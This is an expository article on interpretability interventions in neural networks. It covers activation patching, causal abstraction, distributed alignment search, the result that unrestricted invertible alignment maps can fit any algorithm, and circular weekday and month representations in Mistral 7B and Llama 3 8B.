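# Structured nonlinear interventions on circular, curved and magnitude-coded features in neural networks

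## Features, interventions and intervention classes

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, passing intermediate results between them as long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent and what algorithm the network runs on them. A standard way to test such a claim is an intervention, in which researchers change some of the numbers partway through a run and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Most interventions are linear, meaning that they replace or shift values along straight directions. Structured nonlinear interventions are meant for networks that encode something as an angle on a circle, a position on a curved surface or the magnitude of a vector.

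Suppose a language model receives the text "Two days from Monday is". The model splits the text into tokens, here roughly one per word, and at every layer it holds one vector per token position. Each vector is called an activation, or hidden state. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations, such as the day of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) tests several models on 49 prompts like the one above, combining each of the seven days with durations of one to seven days. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two open models with seven and eight billion parameters, answered 31 and 29 correctly. The older and smaller GPT-2 answered 8 correctly, about what random guessing among weekdays would give.

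### Patching an activation

A simple classifier could probably identify "Monday" from the activation at that token, but this alone does not show that later layers use the information the classifier relies on. Engels and colleagues mention an example from earlier work, in which a language model's activations for the numbers 0 to 100 form a U-shape that has no causal role in the model's answers.

Activation patching directly tests whether the network uses a feature. The researcher first runs the model on one question, such as "Three days from Friday is", and saves the activation at "Friday" in some layer. The researcher then runs the model on "Two days from Monday is", replaces the activation at "Monday" in the same layer with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. Without the edit, the right answer is Wednesday. If the answer becomes Sunday, two days after Friday, then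 the activation carried the starting day and the rest of the network used it. If it becomes Monday, three days after Friday, then the activation also carried the first question's duration or even its finished answer, which is possible because the number comes before the day in the text.

Many papers call the run that supplies the activation "clean" and the one that receives it "dirty"; work on causal abstraction, the theory described below, calls them "source" and "base". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that some researchers use "patching" to include ablation, which overwrites an activation with zeros or an average, and that others use it to include arbitrary transformations. They reserve "interchange intervention" for setting part of the state to exactly the value it has on another input.

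Swapping a whole activation can change several features at once. The vector at "Friday" encodes the day, but perhaps also the duration and the word's position in the sentence. Testing a claim about the day alone requires swapping only the part of the vector that encodes the day, and that part is hard to identify.

### Causal abstraction and the alignment map

To predict what a swap should do, researchers write down a hypothesised algorithm. For the weekday question, the algorithm might store the starting day as a number D from 0 to 6, store the duration N, and output (D + N) modulo 7. A rival algorithm might store only the sum S, with no separate variable for the day. Both answer all 49 questions correctly, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish them, but interventions can. Setting D to Friday in the first algorithm while keeping N at two gives Sunday, whereas copying S from the Friday question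 gives Monday.

Causal abstraction is the theory of when such an algorithm describes a network. Informally, there has to be a map from network states to algorithm states under which interventions on the two agree. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition as

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x))$$

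Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm, $x$ an input, $I \leftarrow i$ an edit that sets some internal quantities $I$ to the values $i$, and $\tau$ the map. Editing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same state as translating the input and the edit first and then running the algorithm.

The map must locate each variable within the activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call the function that does this an alignment map. It re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, which are divided into blocks, one for each variable and one for the remainder. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reserves the remainder block for activity that has no effect on the behaviour under study. The function must be invertible so that, after the edit,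 the researcher can turn the coordinates back into an activation from which the network can continue.

A two-neuron network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand shows that the result of an intervention can depend on the coordinates used. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its weights rotate the input pair by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs, and the output is true if the two neurons sum to more than 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm should output true when the source's first input is swapped in. Swapping the first neuron changes it from −0.34 to 0.60, but this raises the sum only to 1.54, and the network still outputs false. Rotating the pair back by 20 degrees, swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so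 the network outputs true. The network does implement the algorithm, and the first test failed only because it matched each variable to a single neuron.

### Distributed alignment search

In the toy network the weights give the right rotation away. In a trained model somebody has to find it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns it by gradient descent. The alignment map is an orthogonal matrix $R$, a rotation possibly combined with a reflection, which leaves all lengths and angles as they were. For a base activation $h_b$ and a source activation $h_s$, the edited activation is

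$$h' = R^{\top}\big(m \odot R h_s + (1-m) \odot R h_b\big)$$

where $m$ equals 1 on the variable's block of coordinates and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. So the procedure rotates both activations, copies one block from source to base, and rotates back.

To train $R$, the researcher picks a layer, a token position and a block size, and collects many pairs of base and source inputs. The algorithm supplies the label for each pair, which is Sunday for the Monday and Friday questions above. Gradient descent then adjusts $R$ to bring the edited network's answers as close to the labels as possible, while the network's weights stay frozen. With plain DAS, the researcher chooses the block size by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a successor, Boundless DAS, that learns the block size as a mask.

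The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The 49 weekday questions form 2,401 ordered pairs of base and source, so an IIA of 0.9 would mean the network gives the predicted weekday on about 2,161 of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 means all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. A swap that does nothing can still score above zero, because it leaves a correct answer correct whenever base and source share a starting day, which happens in one pair out of seven. On a balanced yes/no task the same happens in one pair out of two, so an IIA of 0.5 there is no better than the score of a swap that does nothing. A score should also be judged differently for a model that misses 18 of the 49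 questions before any edit than for one that misses none, and Sutter and colleagues compare IIA with the network's accuracy without interventions.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs true if the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. The hypothesised algorithm computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, against 0.60 for the best alignment found by a brute-force search over groups of neurons. By the third layer, DAS scored 0.50, the floor. A rival algorithm that only stores the first object scored near 0.5 in every layer. These scores were measured on the training pairs; Sutter and colleagues use held-out pairs, which is safer.

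A second experiment in the same paper shows why a perfect score can mislead. It used BERT, a 2018 language model, further trained to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. DAS found a block in layer 9 that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 1.00. Geiger and colleagues then split that block almost perfectly, at 0.98, into one part for each word's identity. The network had stored the two words there, and the block behaved like a stored relation because replacing both words also replaces the relation between them.

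### The linear representation hypothesis and its parts

DAS with an orthogonal map can isolate a variable only if the variable occupies a flat piece of activation space, such as a line or plane. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features as directions or linear subspaces of activation space. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak form of this claim, that some or many features are encoded this way, from a strong form, that all or the vast majority are. Smith judged the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and warned that more examples of linear features do little to establish that every feature is linear. In a later comment, Smith would have preferred "is wrong" in the title, mainly because of versions of the hypothesis that also give every direction a single human-readable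 meaning.

According to *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024), the hypothesis also claims both that features are directions and that they are one-dimensional. A network could violate either claim and satisfy the other.

Chris Olah addressed this confusion in Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates* (2024) and acknowledged that his team's earlier definition had conflated the two claims. He prefers to define "linear" by two properties, regardless of a feature's dimension: features combine by adding their vectors (Composition as Addition), and a feature grows stronger as its vector grows longer (Intensity as Scaling). A multidimensional feature can have both. Each point on its surface then defines a ray from the origin, where distance along the ray represents intensity and a change in angle represents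 a change in meaning. Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change, but that the field would have to go "back to the drawing board" if the two properties did not hold.

By that standard, a weekday circle is linear. Engels and colleagues, whose work had prompted the note, agree in a footnote that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie within a low-dimensional linear subspace, but call them non-linear in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. They count a feature as irreducibly multidimensional only if no rotation and shift of the coordinates splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, would be two one-dimensional features if they varied independently, even if together they filled a plane.

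A magnitude code departs more seriously from the hypothesis. If a vector's length encodes a token's position in a sequence, it cannot also represent intensity, so the second of Olah's properties fails. Csordás and colleagues aim their counterexample at this part of the hypothesis. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng also distinguish whether a network embeds features linearly from whether a linear function can decode them. Olah's note considers adding something like the second condition but does not settle on it.

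### Four encodings

A circular feature encodes its value as an angle in a plane, so for days of the week, Sunday sits next to Monday. In a curved manifold, the activations for a feature's values lie on or near a curve or curved surface, which may extend through many dimensions. In a magnitude code, such as the onion representation that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks, tokens at different positions in a sequence share the same directions but differ in scale. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned set, called a dictionary. A multidimensional dictionary feature is a group of these vectors that spans a small subspace. These kinds of feature overlap. For example, Engels and colleagues first located their weekday circles by grouping dictionary vectors.

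An intervention can be nonlinear in the map that locates the feature or in the rule that chooses its new value. A circular feature doesn't need a nonlinear map, since a rotation can isolate the weekday in a two-dimensional block, which can then be copied from one question to another without any reference to the circle. The rule matters when the researcher writes a new value instead of copying one. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, the straight-line midpoint between Monday and Thursday lies less than a quarter of the radius from the centre, where there is no weekday. Moving along the arc avoids this. With a magnitude code, the difficulty lies in the map, because no rotation gives each position its own block.

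### Intervention classes

An intervention class is the set of edits that an experimenter allows, and must choose before running the experiment. Overwriting single neurons is one class. Applying any rotation and then swapping a block of coordinates is a larger class, and allowing any invertible function instead of a rotation makes it larger still. Sutter and colleagues include this choice in their definitions, so an algorithm abstracts a network only relative to a stated family of alignment maps.

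A successful experiment shows only that some member of the intervention class made the network behave as the algorithm predicts. This is weaker evidence about the network if the class could easily have succeeded whatever the network computed. A class is trivially expressive if it would always succeed, regardless of the network's computation. The class of all invertible maps is nearly trivially expressive, because Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, it can match any network to any algorithm.

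Linear classes can also be too permissive. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took the result as a check that DAS does not build new behaviour out of random structure. That is fair for the small networks, but the result for the large ones looks more like a warning, because the class became more permissive although its definition had not changed. Size alone can have this effect, since choosing a 256-dimensional subspace of BERT's 768-number activation means setting 131,072 free parameters, compared with 1,532 for a plane in the same space.

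Making the class as small as possible does not solve the problem. In the AND example, an algorithm that the network did implement failed the test when only single-neuron swaps were allowed. For the same reason, Geiger and colleagues do not build linearity into the theory in *Causal Abstraction*. They write that rotations should suffice if the linear representation hypothesis is correct, and that otherwise some features will need nonlinear maps. A researcher can allow a nonlinear edit and restrict it in some other way. Such a restriction is an admissibility constraint if its purpose is to make success informative about the network. For the weekday question, a researcher could fix a plane and a circle in advance and let the edit choose only the angle, which leaves one free number per edit.

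## Why an unrestricted class fits any algorithm, and what a restricted class must fix

Sutter and colleagues prove that whenever a network and an algorithm meet five conditions, there is an invertible alignment map under which every interchange intervention on the network gives exactly the output that the algorithm predicts. None of the five conditions concerns how the network arrives at its answers. If the map can be any invertible function, then, matching the network's behaviour under intervention is little evidence that the network uses the algorithm. This is a reason to fix a plane and a circle in advance, even when the map is trained on intervention outcomes.

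The theorem covers only interchange interventions, and not edits that write arbitrary values into a block.

### The five assumptions

The inputs must be countable, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. Text meets this condition because there are only finitely many strings of each length. Digital images also meet it, but arbitrary real-number inputs, strictly speaking, do not.

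Every layer must also be injective, meaning that different inputs always lead to different hidden states, so the layer keeps all the information about the input, even if it scrambles it. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers have this property with probability 1 if their weights are random and their arithmetic is exact. Other networks can lack it. For the small network in their experiments, they compared the hidden states of 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two that were the same.

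For every layer and every possible answer, there must be a hidden state that makes the remaining layers give that answer without a tie. A language model with many more tokens than activation dimensions could fail to meet this condition, though earlier work suggests that this rarely happens in practice.

The network also needs enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the order the algorithm computes them, with at least one spare neuron in each layer. Finally, the network must solve the task, because otherwise its outputs would differ from the algorithm's even without an intervention.

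These are weak demands on a large language model that is good at its task.

### A network with four possible inputs

A toy network shows how the proof works. It takes two bits, $(a, b)$, so there are four possible inputs, and it must output $a$. Its hidden layer holds two numbers, $h_1 = a$ and $h_2 = b$. The network outputs 1 if $h_1$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and it does not use $h_2$.

An algorithm can also reach the same answers less directly. This one stores $V = a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 when the two bits differ, and then outputs $V$ XOR $b$. The two XORs cancel, so the output is $a$ on all four inputs. Interventions ought to distinguish this algorithm from the network. With (0, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, the algorithm takes $V = 1$ from the source, keeps $b = 0$ from the base, and outputs 1. Swapping $h_1$ or $h_2$ in the network still gives 0, because both inputs have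 $a = 0$.

An invertible nonlinear map can make the network match this algorithm, though no linear map can. For a fixed base, a linear swap turns $h_1$ into a weighted sum of the source's two bits plus a constant, and no threshold on such a sum computes XOR. The nonlinear map relabels each hidden state $(a, b)$ as ($a$ XOR $b$, $b$). This leaves (0, 0) and (1, 0) alone and exchanges (0, 1) with (1, 1), so applying it twice undoes it. For example, if the base is (0, 0) and the source is (0, 1), the base keeps its label and the source becomes (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (1, 0), which maps back to the hidden state (1, 0), and the network outputs 1. The same procedure gives the predicted output for all sixteen ordered pairs of inputs, so the IIA is 1.00 even though the network never computes XOR.

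Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, relabel a circuit with four binary inputs in a similar way. The original circuit stores whether the first two inputs match, along with its final answer. After relabelling, it stores whether the first two match and whether the last two match. They ask whether anyone would want to say that the original circuit implements the relabelled algorithm, and they define implementation only relative to a chosen class of translations. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised earlier versions of this worry, arguing that simple accounts of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation are trivial. Many philosophers assumed that stricter causal requirements would solve the problem. Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that causal requirements are not enough if the translation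 is unrestricted.

XOR was convenient because every combination of $V$ and $b$ belongs to one of the four inputs, but the proof needs a construction that works for any variable. We can number the inputs 0 to 3 and relabel each hidden state as its input's number written twice, so that input 2 becomes (2, 2). Either coordinate then identifies the input, so it determines any variable an algorithm could compute from the input.

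Copying the first coordinate from input 3 into a run on input 1 gives (3, 1). No input produces this pair, so the map's builder can choose which hidden state it stands for. The builder picks an unused state with $h_1$ above 0.5 if the algorithm's prediction for base 1 and source 3 is 1, and one with $h_1$ below 0.5 if the prediction is 0. Four of the sixteen ordered pairs copy an input onto itself and change nothing, so the finished map is a lookup table for the other twelve, written as a change of coordinates.

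The toy example also shows where the assumptions are needed. If two inputs shared a hidden state, no relabelling could tell them apart. If no hidden state gave the output 1, there would be nowhere to put the mixtures that should give 1. The spare coordinate records the base. The four self-copies leave the activation unchanged, so the network's answers must already be right. Countability matters when there are infinitely many inputs. The mixtures are then still countable, while uncountably many hidden states produce each output, because a small enough change to a hidden state does not change the winning answer, so there are always enough hidden states for the mixtures.

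The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The map must be invertible but need not be continuous, so two neighbouring activations may end up far apart. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable.

### What trained maps can fit

A lookup table over every possible sentence could exist in theory, but nobody could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore also measured what gradient descent finds with three kinds of map that differ in flexibility. With the identity map, they left the activation unchanged and searched for the best neurons to swap. The orthogonal map is the one used in DAS. The most flexible is a reversible residual network (RevNet), a neural network that can be inverted exactly. Each of its steps adds to one part of the vector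 a learned nonlinear function of the other part, so subtracting that function undoes the step. More layers and wider layers make the map more flexible.

Their first task was hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of objects from the original DAS experiments. They used a feed-forward network with three layers of 16 neurons, which answered more than 99% of questions correctly. They trained each map on 1,280,000 interventions and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

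The identity map generally did worst. The orthogonal map reproduced the drop in IIA at the third layer from the DAS experiments. The drop disappeared with a ten-layer RevNet, and IIA was close to its maximum in every layer. A researcher with only the orthogonal results might have concluded that the network stores the equalities early and has combined them by layer three. The RevNet results don't indicate this, and they would probably look the same whether or not it was true.

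The most flexible maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights, where a swap that does nothing would score about 50%. These networks do not solve the task, so the theorem does not apply to them. A map cannot correct the network's own answers, because copying an input's block onto itself changes nothing. But nearly every test pair combines two different inputs, which leaves the map plenty of freedom to change the output.

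All three maps failed on one algorithm, the rival that stores only the first object. It scored near 0.5 with DAS and stayed there even with the RevNet. Sutter and colleagues found that the RevNet never got above 0.55 on the full training set of about a million interventions, even when tested on those same interventions. It got above 0.99 on a training set of only 1,000, so it could memorise the small set but not the full one. The fit was also hard because training had almost merged inputs that the task treats alike, although some information separating them remained. In the network's third layer, the closest hidden states that shared both equality values were about 45 times nearer to each other than the closest ones that did not. A flexible map may therefore fail only because it is too small.

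To the extent that small networks can settle anything, the most telling of these experiments used networks that the researchers had trained to implement a chosen algorithm. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other two pairs does. One algorithm stores two conjunctions, "first and middle pairs match" and "middle and last pairs match". Another stores whether the middle pair matches and, separately, whether either outer pair does. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the two conjunctions in its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's variables.

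At that layer, the identity and orthogonal maps correctly distinguished the installed algorithm from its rival. The installed algorithm scored about 1.00 in both networks, while its rival scored about 0.75 in the network with the two conjunctions and about 0.65 in the other. With the RevNet, a more flexible map, both algorithms scored at or near 1.00 in both networks, which hid the difference that had been built in.

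### Language models before and after training

The second main task, indirect object identification, uses language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has a single yes/no variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm outputs the second name for ABAB and the first name for ABBA, which is the pattern in this example.

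Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training, using four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They intervened in the middle layer by swapping half of the activation's dimensions. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learned the task, but a RevNet perfectly aligned the algorithm with all four models when their weights were still random. It also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31-million and 70-million models, which fail the task, though less accurately than before training. The researchers suspect that late in training, the activations of these small models concentrate in a few directions, making the information harder to extract.

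For the largest model they also followed several maps through training. The model itself began to solve the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA on Pythia 410M |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Near-perfect at every checkpoint, including random weights |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Similar, but with a clear dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only after further training |
| Orthogonal | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

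So as training proceeds, a simpler map is enough to reach a near-perfect score. A natural reading is that the model gradually puts the variable into a roughly linear form that later layers can use easily. Sutter and colleagues found this reading intuitive but wrote that they could not formalize it. The orthogonal map's score followed the model's own accuracy more closely than the RevNets' scores did, but it sometimes exceeded that accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

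Low scores were not fully reliable either. Of five versions of the 410-million-parameter model trained from different random seeds, one learned the task but gave poor IIA even with a complex map, which the researchers attributed to poor training of the map. On an untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's training loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly fell, so anyone who stopped at step 5,000 would have reported no alignment.

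In all these experiments, the training and test data shared no sentences, but they did share names. In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues report using different names for training and testing. On the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even complex maps failed. On the trained model, a RevNet still aligned perfectly and the orthogonal map did reasonably well. The maps for the untrained model had apparently relied on the particular names in their training data and had not found anything as general as the ABAB pattern. Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal this, which is a good reason to test maps on values they have never seen and on networks with random weights.

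The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma describes its existence proof as an extreme form of overfitting. The proof assumes perfect knowledge of the hidden states and the network, and it doesn't guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. The paper acknowledges that overfitting can't fully explain its results, since many of its learned maps worked on unseen test data. The dilemma is that linear maps may miss what a network encodes nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps find whatever the researcher is looking for, and there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow between the two. The paper recommends choosing case by case, using linear maps when there is good reason to think a feature is linear and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

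### The older dispute over probes

Researchers had a similar argument about probes a few years earlier. A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If a layer is injective, a flexible enough probe can predict any property that follows from the input, whether or not the network uses it. A simple probe is less prone to this but can miss information encoded in a more complicated form. Researchers couldn't say which kind of probe was right because they had no accepted theory of how networks encode information.

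Sutter and colleagues list several attempts to deal with this, none of which settled the dispute. John Hewitt and Percy Liang controlled for how much a probe can memorise, and Aryaman Arora and colleagues later adapted their method to interventions. Tiago Pimentel, who also co-wrote the theorem, worked with colleagues to measure the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov trained probes using minimum description length, which penalises complicated descriptions of the data.

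Interventions test directly whether a network uses a variable, but they don't settle how complex a probe should be allowed to be. An alignment map contains something like a probe, because it has to extract the variable from the activation before anyone can swap it. In one respect the map is even harder to control. A probe only reads activations, whereas the inverse of an alignment map also determines which activation the later layers receive. In the toy network, the four inputs had fixed hidden states, and the spurious fit came entirely from the twelve mixtures. Limiting how a map reads activations is therefore not enough if its inverse can still produce arbitrary ones.

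### What a class must state in advance

The toy map succeeded because it had a separate entry for every mixture, could assign each mixture to any unused hidden state, and used the algorithm's predictions to choose that state. A class meant to avoid this needs three things fixed before the experiment: its free parameters, the states it can write, and its fit source, meaning the data used to set those parameters.

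The usual baseline for counting parameters is the orthogonal matrix of DAS. A matrix in $d$ dimensions has $d^2$ entries. In an orthogonal one, each of the $d$ columns must have length 1 and each pair of columns must be perpendicular, which imposes $d + d(d-1)/2$ equations. This leaves

$$d^2 - d - \frac{d(d-1)}{2} = \frac{d(d-1)}{2}$$

free parameters. For $d = 4096$, the width of Llama 3 8B's activations, the result is 8,386,560, or about 8.39 million.

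Many of these parameters don't affect a given edit. If the experiment swaps a single block of $k$ coordinates, rotating the axes within the block or within the remainder leaves the edited activation unchanged, so only $k(d-k)$ parameters matter. For a plane in Llama 3 8B, that is 8,188. A sensible rule is to count only the parameters that can change an edited activation, and to count those set once for the whole experiment separately from those chosen for each edit. Copying a block from a source adds no parameters per edit, because the source determines the value, while writing a chosen angle adds one.

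Even a plane learned from intervention outcomes on the weekday questions has more than three times as many free parameters as there are pairs to learn from. There are 2,401 pairs, and they are not independent because they all reuse the same 49 activations. A description of the class should also include the block size, because when Sutter and colleagues used a one-layer RevNet on the trained equality network, IIA rose with both the width of the RevNet and the number of coordinates they swapped.

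The states a class can write are all the activations its edits could produce. An orthogonal swap adds to the base activation a projection of the difference between source and base. Projecting a vector never makes it longer, so the edited activation is never further from the base than the source is. This excludes the distant hidden states that a lookup table could use, although the result may still not resemble anything from a normal run. A general invertible map has no such limit on distance. For a circular feature, the researcher can restrict the edit further by allowing only points on one circle and leaving everything outside its plane as it was in the base.

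Other restrictions include requiring a map and its inverse to be smooth, and limiting how much the map can stretch distances. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines representations using linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector.

The fit source can be activations alone, activations with labels, or intervention outcomes. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, needs only activations. Averaging the activations for each weekday to get seven centroids also requires labels. DAS learns from intervention outcomes, the only source of the three that shows how the network responds to an edit. The builder of the toy map needed that knowledge to assign the twelve mixtures. A map fitted without it could still succeed on a wrong algorithm, but only by luck or because the wrong algorithm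 makes similar predictions.

For this reason, a successful edit is stronger evidence if it was fitted only to activations than if it was equally flexible but trained on intervention outcomes. However, an edit fitted only to activations is also more likely to fail when the hypothesis is right, because later layers may not use the directions along which activations vary most. An edit can also be fitted to outcomes without gradient descent. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the one with the highest IIA has fitted the choice of layer to intervention outcomes, and the same is true of choosing the best token position, block size or random seed.

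### Why the parameter count does not settle triviality

The number of parameters in a class does not reliably indicate whether the class is safe. In the toy network, one class with few parameters is unsafe and another with many is safe.

Its lookup table lists whether the network should output 0 or 1 for each of the twelve mixtures, so a single whole number written in twelve binary digits can specify it. The class of maps indexed by that number has one free parameter, yet it contains a perfect map for every algorithm that solves the task with one stored variable. Conversely, suppose the toy network had 4,094 additional hidden neurons, each computing a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$, with the output still depending only on $h_1$. The orthogonal class would then have all 8.39 million parameters, but it still could not reproduce the XOR algorithm, because the edited $h_1$ would remain a weighted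 sum of the source's bits plus a constant however the matrix mixed the neurons.

If some of the additional neurons were nonlinear, one of them might happen to compute $a$ XOR $b$, or a weighted combination of them might come close. A linear map could then pick out this signal and combine it with a direction that affects the output. This probably helps explain why DAS could raise IIA in untrained networks with very large hidden layers but not in small ones. A small addition to the class can have a similar effect in a trained model. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that following a rotation with an invertible two-by-two matrix was enough to fit spurious features. Whether a class is trivially expressive therefore depends on the activations it acts on as well as on its definition, so researchers have to check it for each network and layer.

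## Circular features: writing a new angle in a plane

Engels and colleagues designed an edit for the weekday circle that leaves the experimenter very little freedom. They fitted a plane and a circle to each model's activations without looking at intervention outcomes, then chose only a day on that circle for each edit.

Finding the circle did not show that a model uses it to answer the weekday questions, because GPT-2 also has the seven days in order around a circle but fails those questions. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites other recent work in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but does not compute with it.

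### The procedure

The full prompt is "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". The edit changes the activation at the token "Monday" in a single layer. To prepare the edit, the experimenter collects the activations at the day's token across the prompts, runs principal component analysis on them, and keeps the five directions along which they vary most. Activations in Mistral 7B have 4,096 numbers, so the five directions form a 5-by-4,096 matrix $W$, and $Wh$ gives the coordinates of an activation $h$ along those directions.

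The experimenter then fits a circular probe. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day $\alpha$ belongs at the point

$$\text{circle}(\alpha) = \big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

The probe is a 2-by-5 matrix $P$. Least squares sets its ten entries so that $PWh$ lands as close as possible to the right point for every prompt $j$:

$$P = \arg\min_{P'} \sum_j \big\| P' W h_j - \text{circle}(\alpha_j) \big\|^2$$

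To write a new day $\alpha'$, the edit replaces the whole activation with

$$h' = \bar{h} + W^{\top} P^{+}\big(\text{circle}(\alpha') - P W \bar{h}\big)$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over all the prompts, and $P^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$, which turns a point in the plane into the shortest five-coordinate vector that the probe maps to that point. So the edit puts the new day on the circle and sets everything else to its average (mean ablation).

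The published formula subtracts $\bar{h}$ itself inside the brackets. This must be a misprint, because a point on the circle has two coordinates and $\bar{h}$ has 4,096. The mean has to be multiplied by $PW$ first, as it is above. Applying $PW$ to $h'$ then gives exactly $\text{circle}(\alpha')$, since $WW^{\top}$ and $PP^{+}$ are both identity matrices. The correction is small if the probe fits well, because the seven target points average to (0, 0) and the probe then maps the mean activation close to the centre.

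Suppose we want to change Monday to Thursday. Monday is at (1, 0). Thursday is day 3, so its angle is three sevenths of a full turn, or 154.3 degrees, and its point is (−0.90, 0.43). If the probe maps the mean activation to (0.02, −0.01), the bracketed term in the formula is (−0.92, 0.44). The pseudoinverse and $W^{\top}$ map this to a 4,096-dimensional vector, which we add to the mean. If later layers read the day from the circle, the answer to "Two days from Monday is" should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

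The formula's only input is the label "Thursday". It uses neither the original Monday activation nor an activation from a Thursday prompt. Averaging also removes any information about the duration from the day's token, but the model can still get that information from the token "Two", which the edit doesn't change.

One weakness is that the edit inverts a probe, and the directions from which a probe best decodes the day may not be the directions along which the activation changes with the day. The matrix $P$ can also stretch one axis more than the other, which makes the unit circle in the probe's coordinates an ellipse in activation space. The edit may therefore write an activation for Thursday that differs from the Thursday centroid, even though the probe decodes both as Thursday.

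### What happened in Mistral and Llama

Engels and colleagues ran the edit on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using the 49 weekday prompts and 144 similar ones about months, such as "Four months from January is". The circle for months has twelve points instead of seven. Both models did much better on months than on weekdays. Llama answered 143 of the 144 month prompts correctly and Mistral answered 125, while GPT-2 answered only 10. Neither Mistral nor Llama could do the same arithmetic when the prompt stated it as plain modular addition.

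Each prompt received an edit for every other possible day or month, which makes 294 weekday edits and 1,584 month edits per layer. (The paper's main text describes the duration as the thing that varies between runs, but its formula and its counts fit a change of starting day.) Engels and colleagues compared the circle edit with three others at the same token:

| Edit | What it writes about the day | What happens to the rest of the activation |
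|---|---|---|
| Circle | A point on the fitted circle | Set to the average |
| Five components | All five coordinates from a run with the target day | Left unchanged |
| Whole activation | Everything from a run with the target day | Replaced too |
| Average | Nothing | Set to the average |

They scored edits by logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting its scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the original answer's logit minus the target answer's, so a more negative value means a more effective edit. At layer 8 of Mistral, the circle edit averaged −2.58 on weekdays, so the target answer was typically about 13 times as probable as the original.

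In the early layers, the circle edit had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, for both models and both tasks. It usually did better than swapping the five components. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt, so changing the day at its own token after that has little effect.

The strongest part of this evidence is that the circle edit nearly matches the whole-activation swap, whose effect is about the largest that any edit of the day at this token could achieve. The circle edit's advantage over the five-component swap is harder to interpret, because the two edits differ both in what they write and in how they treat the rest of the activation. If Mistral holds a second copy of "Monday" outside the five components, the five-component swap leaves it in place to compete with the new day, while the circle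 edit averages it away. A fairer comparison would average the rest of the activation in both cases.

Because the formula depends only on the target day, the 294 weekday edits at a given layer write only seven different activations. Engels and colleagues calculate their error bars as if the 294 results were independent samples, so the bars are probably too narrow.

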